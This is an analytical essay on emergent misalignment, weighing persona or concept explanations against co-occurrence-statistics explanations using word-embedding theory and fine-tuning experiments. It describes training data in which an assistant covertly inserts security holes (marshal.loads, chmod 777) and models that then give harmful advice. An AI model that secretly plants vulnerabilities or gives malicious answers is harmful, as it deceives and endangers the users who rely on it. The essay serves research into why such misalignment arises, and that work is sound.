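# Whether concept-level and surface-statistical explanations of fine-tuning generalization can be told apart

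## The two explanations and what would count as telling them apart

Fine-tuning generalization is any change that fine-tuning makes in a language model's behaviour on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on examples of one kind. This changes how the model handles that kind of input and often how it handles others, sometimes unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a chat model to insert security holes into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples.

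Fine-tuning a model to write bad code can also change what it suggests to someone who is short of money, and there are two kinds of explanation for this. On a concept-level explanation, the fine-tuning update changes an internal variable that represents one concept across many wordings and topics (perhaps the speaker's ill will), so behaviour changes wherever the model uses that variable. On a surface-statistical explanation, the update spreads from one input to another according to how their words and texts are associated in the pretraining data. Whether these explanations are rivals depends on what exactly each one claims, and one version of the surface-statistical explanation may be the concept-level explanation in different words.

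### How a model gets its behaviour, and where researchers look for it

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text to predict how documents such as news stories, code and forum threads continue. The result is called a base model. To continue a forum argument well, the model has to keep track of what the participants want and how they write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore argues that pretraining leaves it with many personas, which are kinds of speakers or characters it has learned to imitate.

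Developers then post-train the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant replies the way they want. Fine-tuning is any further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the insecure-code experiment, researchers further fine-tuned a model that had already been post-trained.

In its simplest form, fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the example answers more probable. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should respond to other inputs. But the model uses the same parameters for every input, so training it on code also changes the computation it uses to give marriage advice. The size of that change depends on how pretraining organized the model internally.

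Researchers can see some of that arrangement. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network revises. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in this space along which researchers can read out or change a concept. For example, the AI company Anthropic describes persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. When a prompt leads the model to answer in an evil way, its activations shift along the "evil" direction before it responds.

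Researchers usually read a property from a model's activations with a linear probe, a simple trained classifier that in effect takes a weighted sum of the activations. Probes can also recover quantities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) discusses probes that recover the latitude and longitude of cities. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so researchers also intervene. They add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove it (ablation) and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

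### Three claims where there seemed to be two

"Statistics" can mean two different things here, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. Let A be something in the fine-tuning data, such as a piece of insecure code, and B something outside it, such as a request for advice.

1. Direct counts: training on A changes behaviour on B to the degree that A and B appeared near each other in the pretraining text. This is direct co-occurrence.
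2. Co-occurrence structure: training on A changes behaviour on B to the degree that the model's compressed summary of the whole table of counts puts A and B close together. The two may never have met in any document.
3. Concept: training on A changes one internal variable that the model uses across wordings, topics and formats, and behaviour on B changes if the model uses that variable there.

If the direct-count claim is right, the insecure-code model should give harmful answers first about hacking and stolen passwords, which appear on the same web pages as discussions of insecure code, and hardly at all about a quarrel with a spouse. If the structure claim is right, its answers about the quarrel could also become harmful, provided that insecure code and cruel advice appear in similar contexts in the pretraining text, such as scams, contempt, and people boasting about what they got away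 with. If the concept claim is right, the model has something like a variable for whether the speaker means harm, fine-tuning increases it, and every answer that depends on the speaker's intentions gets worse.

Direct counts and concepts lead to different predictions in cases that are easy to invent. For example, news reports often mention arsonists and firefighters together, while arsonists and poisoners presumably share a paragraph much less often. If a model is fine-tuned to speak admiringly of arsonists, the admiration should spread more to firefighters than to poisoners if direct counts govern the spread, and more to poisoners if a concept such as "people who hurt others on purpose" governs it. Another test is to delete every document in which A and B both occur from the pretraining text. This removes the direct-count link, but a concept link should survive as long as the remaining text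 is enough for the model to learn the concept.

Karkada and colleagues tried roughly this kind of deletion on word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a list of numbers based only on how often words appear together. The names of the months normally form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained after the researchers removed every count of one month appearing with another, because many other words appear more often with months from one part of the year. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August, while "beach" appears more with August. The time of year is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear in a text.

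So direct counts can't be the whole story about how even a very simple model organises words. (The experiment involved no fine-tuning. It concerns where words sit, and whether an update travels along the same lines is a further question.)

The months are much less useful for separating structure from concept. After the deletion, the embeddings still contained a pattern that tracks the time of year and that month names share with winter sports and weather. Someone who favours co-occurrence structure can point out that this pattern came from a table of counts, while someone who favours concepts can point out that it is a single variable that stands for the season and applies to words that never occur together. Both are right, because the structure claim, read this way, is about where the variable came from, and the concept claim is about what it does once it exists.

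They don't have to coincide, though. A compressed summary might consist of separate links, one from insecure code to hacking talk, another from hacking talk to fraud, and a third from fraud to callous advice, with no single quantity common to all of them. Ablating any one direction would then block only some of these links, whereas ablating a true shared variable should stop the spread nearly everywhere.

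Context could also help distinguish the two explanations. "I would recommend drinking this" and "I would never recommend drinking this" contain almost the same words, so a summary of word pairs would barely distinguish them, while a variable for the speaker's intentions should separate them easily. Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings. They found similar geometry in large language models, but they say their theory doesn't yet explain how those models adapt a word's representation to its context.

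A defender of the co-occurrence explanation can reply that word pairs are only the simplest case, and that a large model also learns which phrases and passages occur together and which kinds of author write which kinds of passage. This is surely true, but a statistical summary of kinds of author and what they write is hard to distinguish from a set of personas. To make a claim distinct from the concept-level explanation, defenders have to specify which items are counted together, within what distance, and how the model compresses those counts.

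The concept claim needs to be equally specific. "The model learned a bad persona" leaves open whether the persona is malicious or merely sarcastic, and those two would answer a frightened person's medical question quite differently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) makes the related criticism that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the induced persona will be or whether it accounts for all of the model's behaviour.

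### Who leans which way

Marks and colleagues argue most clearly for the concept-level explanation. To predict the effect of training on a response y to an input x, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training should then make the assistant more like that sort of character. Someone who quietly plants vulnerabilities in a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious, even on topics far from code.

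OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes a mechanism for the concept-level explanation. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a "misaligned persona" direction that the model learned in pretraining, and the pretraining passages that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally dubious characters. Soligo et al. also lean towards this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, where they report that different harmful fine-tunes converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. One reason they give for this convergence is partly statistical, since they find that the general direction affects the model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow direction that would have fitted the task.

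In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) describe persona features as a leading account of emergent misalignment and find that steering them raises or lowers misalignment. They also find that fine-tuning on human-written documents does not reliably produce emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content does. Persona theorists can answer that a document shows some other person behaving badly while a question-and-answer pair shows the assistant doing it, but this would mean that content alone doesn't select the persona.

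The sceptics are a mixed group. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the talk of an evil persona and argue that harm spreads predictably, more strongly to questions closer to the fine-tuning data. But they measure closeness in the model's own activations, the same space in which concept directions are found. Their finding is therefore evidence against a wholesale switch of character, but it does little to decide between the surface-statistical and concept-level explanations.

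*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but that a difference in response length largely explained the apparent effect. Here "surface" means quirks of the fine-tuning set. Such quirks are a serious concern for the experiments, but claiming that they explain the results is different from claiming that updates follow associations in the pretraining text.

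A commenter on an online forum, replying to a post about follow-up experiments on emergent misalignment, doubted that the results deserved a special name. The commenter argued that fine-tuning pushes the model towards everything that resembles the training examples, in proportion to the resemblance, and never isolates their exact lesson. On this view, training on insecure Python for a login page affects other insecure Python most, other programming languages somewhat less, and ordinary conversation only a little. Bad medical advice spreads easily to bad relationship advice because both are advice, while the jump from code to advice is hard. The commenter concluded that misalignment generalizes like any other concept, "in proportion to the conceptual network encoded in the training data".

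That sentence combines terms from both explanations. "Conceptual network" belongs to the concept-level explanation, while "encoded in the training data" and "in proportion to" belong to the statistical one. The commenter means similarity between concepts as the pretrained model has learned them. A claim about direct counts would be bold and probably wrong, but Marks and colleagues could probably accept the sentence as a claim about co-occurrence structure. The commenter mainly disputes that misalignment is special among concepts, and guesses that post-training makes it look special by teaching "aligned" and "misaligned" as a single contrast. Betley and colleagues report the effect in base models as well, so post-training can't be the whole cause.

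### What a discriminating test requires

A discriminating test is an observation for which the two explanations predict different results in advance. The arsonist example would distinguish an explanation based on direct counts from one based on concepts. Much of the evidence people cite in this debate fails to meet this standard in one of three ways.

Both explanations predict some results, including the insecure-code finding. Harmful answers should appear on other topics if the model has a variable for ill will, but also if texts by ill-meaning people share much of their vocabulary and contexts. Successful steering is similarly weak evidence against the structure claim, because adding more of a direction that the model uses to choose its words will change those words even if the direction arose entirely from counts.

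Other results fit an explanation only because someone adjusted it afterwards. Marks and colleagues acknowledge behaviour that doesn't fit their account well, such as an assistant that denies that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirms it a line later, or strings of gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the underlying model is trying to portray the assistant and failing, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. This may well be correct, but they added it after the behaviour was known, and it is hard to think of odd behaviour that a similar adjustment wouldn't cover.

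A critic in the online discussion of their essay objected that most insecure code comes from badly taught programmers who wish nobody ill, so the persona account would also have been used to explain a fine-tuned model that stayed pleasant on other topics. The reply was that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, which careless programmers seldom do, and that the fair comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. For this dataset, the reply seems stronger than the objection. The critic's broader demand for surprising predictions made in advance is still valid, but it applies just as much to surface-statistical explanations, because someone with enough text can find a chain of associations between any two topics after the fact.

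The third way to fall short, and the hardest to notice, is to use a measuring tool that may have an answer built into it. A linear probe trained on responses that people have sorted into "evil" and "kind" will very likely find a direction for evil, whether the model treats evil as one concept or as many loosely related ones. OpenAI looked for its persona feature with a tool trained on the base model's activations, on the hypothesis that the features that matter for generalization form during pretraining. This was reasonable, but features that fine-tuning builds from scratch would be hard to detect with such a tool. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own evidence. Representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will keep finding reuse for that reason.

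Measures of behaviour have the same problem. In many of these studies, a second language model scores how misaligned the answers are, and the researchers report a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Because a single rate measures misalignment as one quantity, it can't show whether fine-tuning changed one variable or several.

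A test that avoids these problems would take its association counts from the pretraining text, because any similarity measured inside the model reflects both counts and concepts. It would also specify the concept in advance and examine pairs for which the counts and the concept lead to different predictions. Outsiders can't count associations for a model like GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its pretraining text. Word embeddings are much easier to test this way because they are learned only from pair counts.

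## How word co-occurrence counts produce linear concept directions

A word embedding can learn only from counts of how often pairs of words occur together, so any concept direction in it must come from those counts. Karkada and colleagues calculate, from the counts alone, where groups of words will end up in the embedding. The same mathematics can be used to calculate how far a fine-tuning update would spread, at least in a very simple model.

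### From counts to coordinates

Their text is English Wikipedia, cut down to its 25,000 most common words, which leaves about 2.7 billion words of running text. For every pair of words i and j, the researchers count how often the two appear within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight, and convert the counts into a probability P(i,j). P(i) is the overall probability of word i. If words fell at random, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, measures how far each pair departs from that:

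M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

A word pair that co-occurs exactly as often as expected by chance gets a value of 0. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as that gets about 0.67, and one that co-occurs half as often gets about −0.67. A pair that never co-occurs gets −2, the lowest possible value.

M* closely approximates an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)). For a pair of words that co-occurs twice as often as chance predicts, PMI is 0.69, which is close to M*. The two measures differ for rare pairs. The PMI of two words that never co-occur is minus infinity, and an algorithm that fits PMI by least squares wastes much of its capacity on such pairs.

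Researchers have known since 2014 that word2vec, a standard embedding algorithm, would reproduce the whole PMI table if its embeddings had enough dimensions. In practice, embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so word2vec can only learn a compressed version of the table, and for a long time it was unclear which version it learns.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a close approximation of word2vec that replaces its loss with a simpler polynomial and uses convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to finding a list of d numbers for each word so that the inner product of any two words' lists (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) matches the M* entry for those words as closely as possible. The best solution uses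 the top d eigenmodes of M*.

An eigenmode consists of an eigenvector, φ, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much of the table's pattern those scores account for. A word's coordinate along the eigenmode's direction is its score multiplied by the square root of λ. On Wikipedia, each of the strongest directions corresponds to a recognizable topic. The model learns the directions one at a time, strongest first, because the time it takes to learn each one is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

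The proof covers only the approximation to word2vec. With arbitrary weights on the word pairs, the factorization problem is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), and it isn't known which compressed table training finds. The support for applying the result to word2vec comes from experiments, in which the two kinds of embedding learn similar directions in a similar order and do about equally well on standard tests.

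### Four words

As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a language of four words and this table M:

| | doctor | nurse | guitar | drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| nurse | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| guitar | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| drum | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Doctor and nurse appear together nearly twice as often as chance would predict, and doctor and guitar about two-thirds as often as chance would predict. The top eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.4, gives doctor and nurse a score of +½ and guitar and drum a score of −½. The next eigenvector (eigenvalue 0.8) gives all four words the same score, and the last two (eigenvalue 0.4 each) separate doctor from nurse and guitar from drum.

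In a one-dimensional embedding, doctor and nurse are both at about 0.77, which gives them an inner product of 0.6, and guitar and drum are both at about −0.77. No one labeled any word as medical, but the embedding has a medicine–music direction, and a linear probe would identify the medical words perfectly.

### Why the months form a circle and the years a curve

How often two months appear together on Wikipedia depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often as June and August. Shifting every month forward by the same amount therefore leaves the co-occurrence counts almost unchanged, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry.

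If shifting all the rows and columns of a table by the same number of places leaves it unchanged, sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of it. For the months, the strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year. Each month's two main coordinates are therefore the cosine and sine of its position in the year, which place the months in a circle like the hours on a clock face. Weaker pairs complete two or more cycles per year, and the two-cycle wave bends the circle into a saddle in a three-dimensional plot.

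The slow waves dominate because the association between two months fades smoothly as the gap between them grows. When it fades exponentially, the size of the nth wave is √(2σ/(1+σ²k²)), which shrinks as the wave's frequency k = πn increases. Here σ measures how slowly the association fades.

Years, by contrast, don't wrap around. Because 2020 isn't next to 1700, the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles, and the two strongest trace an open curve. Smaller waves add ripples. The curve has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the co-occurrence counts for those years don't follow the same pattern as those for other years.

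A linear probe can read the year from these waves, much as adding sine waves together can produce a straight ramp. Using more waves makes the reading more precise. The researchers trained probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020, and the training error fell with each added wave at about the rate they had predicted.

Probes can recover dates or places from a large model, but the same kind of probe also works on a model that has learned only which words appear near which. The large model may have a concept of time or geography, but the probe's success can't count against the claim that word co-occurrence produces these directions.

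The "concept direction" found in the circle of months can also depend on which categories the researcher chooses to compare. The sine and cosine waves have equal eigenvalues, so the counts determine the plane in which the months lie but not any particular axis within it. A probe trained on winter and summer will find a direction at right angles to the one found by a probe trained on spring and autumn.

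Fine-tuning research is usually about categories, such as malicious people or bad advice, which are not much like calendars. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the theory to categories. They use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by "is-a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal), and find that words closer together in this tree co-occur more. From this pattern, they prove that the strongest informative eigenvectors separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, while weaker ones separate narrower branches, such as birds and fish. The predicted splits appear in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, uses to choose its output words.

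An earlier explanation of this geometry is that a model should be able to change a bird into a fish without changing how likely the thing is to be an animal, so the bird–fish direction should be at right angles to the animal direction. Nava and Wyart reply that pair statistics produce approximately the same angles without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar explanation for binary attributes such as gender. It derives the arithmetic in which king minus man plus woman comes out near queen from co-occurrence counts that depend on such attributes.

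These results cover nouns with one clear meaning. The category "people who hurt others on purpose" probably affects the counts too, but it has no well-defined place in WordNet.

### Do large models match?

Karkada and colleagues also gave short prompts, such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, to Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, and recorded its activations at the final word. The activations for months formed a circle, and those for years formed an open, rippled curve. For US states, the values along the main directions of the activations varied slowly across the map, as a model based only on distance predicts.

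The resemblance is strong, but there are other influences. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than their dates justify. Its strongest direction for the states marks whether a name has two parts, like New York, and the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

The Wikipedia embeddings, which reflect counts from the whole corpus, place May off the circle because "may" is also a verb and both uses share one position. Gemma misplaces May in the same way when the month stands alone. If the prompt makes clear that a month is meant, something in the network moves May back toward the circle as the activations pass through the layers.

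As evidence about origins, the match deserves some weight, because the theory gives the shape of the curve in advance, including the relative size of its ripples. "The model has a concept of the calendar" predicts much less. (The counts come from Wikipedia rather than from Gemma's own training text, which makes the agreement a little more impressive.)

### Emptying the counts between months

The abstract of the 2026 paper describes its robustness test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. According to the appendix, however, Karkada and colleagues edited the co-occurrence table rather than the text. They set P(i,j) to P(i)P(j) for every pair of months, which made every month–month entry of M* equal to 0.

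Cutting the sentences that contain two months would push P(i,j) towards zero and the entry towards −2, as if months appeared together less often than chance. It would also remove some of the places where a month appears next to "snow" or "harvest". In the edited table, months appear together at the chance rate and their other associations stay intact. The paper cites a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues in which word analogies survived even after the researchers deleted the sentences that contained the word pairs.

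The four-word table shows why some of the structure survives. Changing the doctor–nurse entry alone to 0 lowers the top eigenvalue from 2.4 to about 2.15, but its eigenvector still puts doctor and nurse on one side and the instruments on the other. In a one-dimensional embedding, the inner product of doctor and nurse is still about 0.35, because both words rarely co-occur with guitar and drum.

At full dimension, with four coordinates per word, the inner product is exactly 0 because the embedding can reproduce every entry of the edited table. The link is already gone at two dimensions, where the inner product drops to about −0.15. The edit strengthens a direction that separates doctor from nurse, and two dimensions are enough for the embedding to include it.

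Four words are too few to make a concept's representation stable. Suppose that medicine and music have 50 words each, with the same three numbers in the table. Erasing the doctor–nurse entry then lowers their one-dimensional inner product only from 0.504 to about 0.49, because the positions of doctor and nurse also depend on each word's associations with 98 others.

For the months, Karkada and colleagues make this argument with a latent variable, the time of year t. They assume that each seasonal word i has a peak time t(i), and that its probability at time t is its usual probability multiplied by 1 + g(t − t(i)), where g is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. They also assume that, once the season is given, the words appear independently. Averaging over the year then gives

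P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t(i) − t(j))]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. So the translation symmetry no longer has to be assumed separately. It follows from having a season that influences many words.

Let N be the number of seasonal words. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, but the months always occupy only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. If the vocabulary is large enough, erasing those entries barely changes the strongest eigenvectors, so the months keep their positions.

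In the Wikipedia test, the months still formed a circle in the right order at 1,000 dimensions, which is 4 percent of the possible directions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Their inner products closely matched the month–month entries that the researchers had erased. The paper claims robustness at "intermediate" or "moderate" dimension, and its argument concerns a fixed dimension as the vocabulary grows, so it doesn't guarantee that the circle survives at every dimension.

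(The toy result of exactly 0 at full dimension also needs a table without negative eigenvalues. Wikipedia's M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so even a full-dimensional embedding of the standard kind doesn't simply copy its entries.)

The researchers then checked whether the seasons were responsible for the circle. They built a much smaller table from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to 0, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. This control is the most convincing part of the test because it shows that not just any set of extra words produces the circle.

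### Facts are a harder case

Hundreds of words carry information about the season, but very few carry information about who plays the trumpet, so direct co-occurrence may matter more for facts like who plays the trumpet. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts of this kind in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, all of which have public pretraining text.

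They took 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's activations for the subject (France) to the activations that produce the object (Paris). Then they tested whether they could use the map to change the model's answer, for example by editing the representation of Miles Davis so that the model says he plays the guitar. Their "causality" score is the share of such edits that work.

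The score rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared in the same stretch of training text (r = 0.82). The frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59) predicted it less well. Nearly perfect maps appeared once the average passed about 1,000 joint appearances in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo. In the OLMo models, which the researchers could follow through training, it made little difference when a relation reached its threshold. Frequent relations had good linear maps very early.

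A model can answer correctly without such a concept-like linear map, though, when the related words rarely appear together in the training data. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. Those stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average.

This evidence need not conflict with the month test, although it appears to favour direct counts. Each relation has one map shared by all its pairs, and the counts are averages over the relation. When Merullo and colleagues tried to infer the counts for particular pairs from the quality of the maps, they did barely better than guessing the average.

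Their result is also a correlation. Countries and cities that often appear together probably also share much other text about maps, governments and travel, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this indirect evidence from that of the joint mentions. Retraining a model without the joint mentions would separate them. The correlation is still a reason for caution when forecasting fine-tuning from how easily a linear probe reads a property, since an easily read property may simply be one that the pretraining text mentions often.

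### One step of fine-tuning

The simplest way to add fine-tuning to this account is to keep every word's embedding fixed and train only a readout, a list of weights u that turns an embedding into a score. If w(j) is the embedding of word j, the word's score is f(j) = u·w(j). The score might measure how warm the model's descriptions of something are.

Now train on one word, i. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is a multiple of w(i), because the score of i is u·w(i). One gradient step therefore adds η·e·w(i) to the readout, where η is the step size and e says how far, and in which direction, the example pushes the score. For any other word j, the score changes by

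Δf(j) = η·e·(w(i)·w(j))

The update spreads in proportion to the inner product. And because the embeddings come from the eigenmodes of M*, that inner product is

w(i)·w(j) = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + … + λ_dφ_d(i)φ_d(j)

Each term on the right-hand side belongs to one direction and is large when both words lie far along it, so the sum measures how much i and j share along the model's concept directions. The sum is also the entry for i and j in the compressed co-occurrence table. "The update moved along the concept" and "the update moved along the co-occurrence structure" are therefore the same claim about this number.

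In the one-dimensional toy model, training on "doctor" raises the scores of "doctor" and "nurse" equally and lowers those of "guitar" and "drum" by the same amount. "Nurse" still rises as much as "doctor" when the doctor–nurse entry is removed from the table. At full dimension with the original table, the scores change in proportion to the entries in the doctor row, which are 1 for "doctor", 0.6 for "nurse" and −0.4 for each instrument. If the doctor–nurse entry is removed at full dimension, the score of "nurse" doesn't change. The direct-count claim therefore follows from the formula when the embeddings are uncompressed, and the month test suggests that real embeddings are far from uncompressed.

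Ablation is meant to test whether a shared variable carries the spread. In a two-dimensional version of the original toy model, the inner product of "doctor" and "nurse" is 0.8. Removing the medicine–music direction lowers it to 0.2, the same value as for every other word, including instruments, so the preference for medical words disappears. This result appears to support the concept claim, but a researcher could also have calculated it beforehand from the table, because the ablation deletes one term of the sum.

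It is still meaningful to ask whether one direction accounts for most of the effect or many directions each contribute a little. In this model, the answer depends on the eigenvalues and the scores, which both come from the co-occurrence counts. No experiment on the model could support the concept claim over the structure claim, because both predict the same results.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied an earlier form of this argument to how children learn categories. Their linear network has one hidden layer and learns which properties belong to which items, such as that canaries fly and oaks have bark. Its hidden representations come from the strongest modes of the item–property table, much as embeddings come from M*. When the items form a ring, those modes are waves, as they are for the months.

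They then teach the network that a pine has a new property x, adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to x. The network's prediction of x for another item j is h(i)·h(j)/‖h(i)‖², where h(i) and h(j) are the hidden representations of the pine and of item j. The formula above gives this result when training continues until the network has fully learned that a pine has x.

Their analysis also shows how spreading changes during training, which the single step leaves out. Early on, the network has learned only the broadest distinctions, so a new fact about a pine spreads to many items. Later it spreads to fewer. At one stage the network predicts that salmon can fly, although no training example supports this, because it has learned what separates animals from plants but not yet what separates birds from fish. The table of associations stays the same throughout. A structure claim can therefore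 predict how far a fact will spread only if it includes how much of the table the model has learned.

### What changes in a deep network

Fine-tuning a language model usually changes weights in many layers, so the representations change along with the readout. A similar formula still holds for a sufficiently small step, with gradients in place of embeddings. A training step on input i changes f(j) in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of f(i) and f(j) with respect to all the weights being trained. These gradients depend on the activations at every layer and on how later layers use them, so two inputs with similar activations can still have quite different gradients. The gradients also change during training, so the effect of the first step may be a poor predictor of the effects of much later steps.

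A deep network also doesn't have one fixed vector for each word, as the example of May showed. Its inputs are passages, and the theorem about M* doesn't cover how to combine pair counts into the representation of a passage. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so what they learn later may build on pair counts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach from word pairs to next-token prediction and describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics. If a larger table of these statistics replaces the table of word pairs, the statistical claim is again identical to the concept claim, as long as the model is linear.

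Nonlinearity is the most serious problem for the identity. In the linear model, each shared direction contributes its own term regardless of the values of the others, but in a deep network one variable can determine whether another has any effect. For example, a variable for the speaker's ill will might change the advice given to a stranger but not the answer to an arithmetic problem. No single inner product between word vectors captures that dependence. Saxe and colleagues note that their linear network can't perform context-dependent computation, reason about other minds or keep track of who did what to whom, which are roughly the abilities a persona would require.

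No known formula predicts from pretraining co-occurrence counts whether training a chat model on insecure Python will make its advice about a quarrel worse, so researchers have to train the model and test it.

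## Experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The insecure-code experiment started most of this research. Betley and colleagues ran it mainly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that customers could fine-tune, with about 6,000 training examples. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. The referees disagreed about whether the result was surprising, and much of the informal case for a concept-level explanation depends on it being surprising.

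### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In one training example, the user is building a medical app and supplies a Python template with a gap where the app receives a patient's insurance details. The assistant fills the gap with a line that unpacks the data with marshal.loads, a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. A co-author of the persona selection essay estimates that in about a sixth of the examples the assistant adds "chmod 777" without being asked. This setting lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file.

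Betley and colleagues tried to keep mentions of harm out of the code. They removed comments, searched for security-related keywords and inspected the variable names. The words "kill" and "exploit" never appear in the dataset, and "payload" appears five times, in ordinary function calls.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight main questions and another 48 that they had preregistered, or committed to in advance. A judge model based on GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers from most analyses.

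The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot with the model and the questions. One referee complained that, on the preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 percent of the time or less. The researchers replied that the newer GPT-4.1 had much higher rates than GPT-4o on the same questions. They also cited a 2025 follow-up by Chua and colleagues, which reused their evaluation questions. In that study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and between 40 and 51 percent of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached only 18 percent after training on the medical advice, 14 percent on the security advice and 5 percent on the legal advice.

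Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model separately on insecure and secure code, with the training data formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model gave misaligned answers 58 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 2.6 percent of the time after training on secure code. The effect was far smaller when they used a different format.

Larger models mostly show more of the effect. GPT-4o had a higher rate than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and Turner and colleagues (2025) found that the rate rose with size in two of the three model families they tested. This trend counts slightly against the simplest statistical theory. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, a new fact spreads less widely once the network has learned finer distinctions, and larger language models presumably draw finer distinctions between bad code and cruel advice. The trend is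 easier to explain if larger models represent a variable for malice better and use it more widely. But developers also train models of different sizes differently, so I wouldn't put much weight on this trend.

### What the controls exclude

In the most informative control, the users ask for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant's answers contain the same code as before. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

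The code tokens alone therefore can't be responsible. If training on marshal.loads made cruel advice more likely simply because such lines appear near malicious talk on the web, it should have done so here too, since the model learned to produce the same lines.

The control doesn't rule out an effect of the request's wording. "For my security class" followed by insecure code resembles a textbook or a course website, and a model could learn that resemblance from the passages that tend to occur together. One referee raised nearly the same objection, suggesting that the educational prompts might act as "strong contextual anchors" that override the generalization, without the model perceiving any deception in the other dataset. The researchers answered that harmful advice in other fields also causes misalignment, and that other groups had found persona features inside the models. These are reasons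 to take personas seriously, but they don't separate the effect of a request's wording from the effect of the intention behind the answer.

Some of the difference between the two datasets could also come from the size of the update rather than its direction. In the one-step formula for a linear readout, the change in behaviour is proportional to e, the error on the training example. A model already assigns insecure code a higher probability when the prompt requests it, so e is smaller and fine-tuning changes the model less.

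A more precise control would keep the classroom wording but restore the deception. The user could ask for a *safe* login page to show to a security class, and the assistant could add a vulnerability without disclosing it. If broad misalignment returned, that would show that the classroom wording wasn't what had prevented it.

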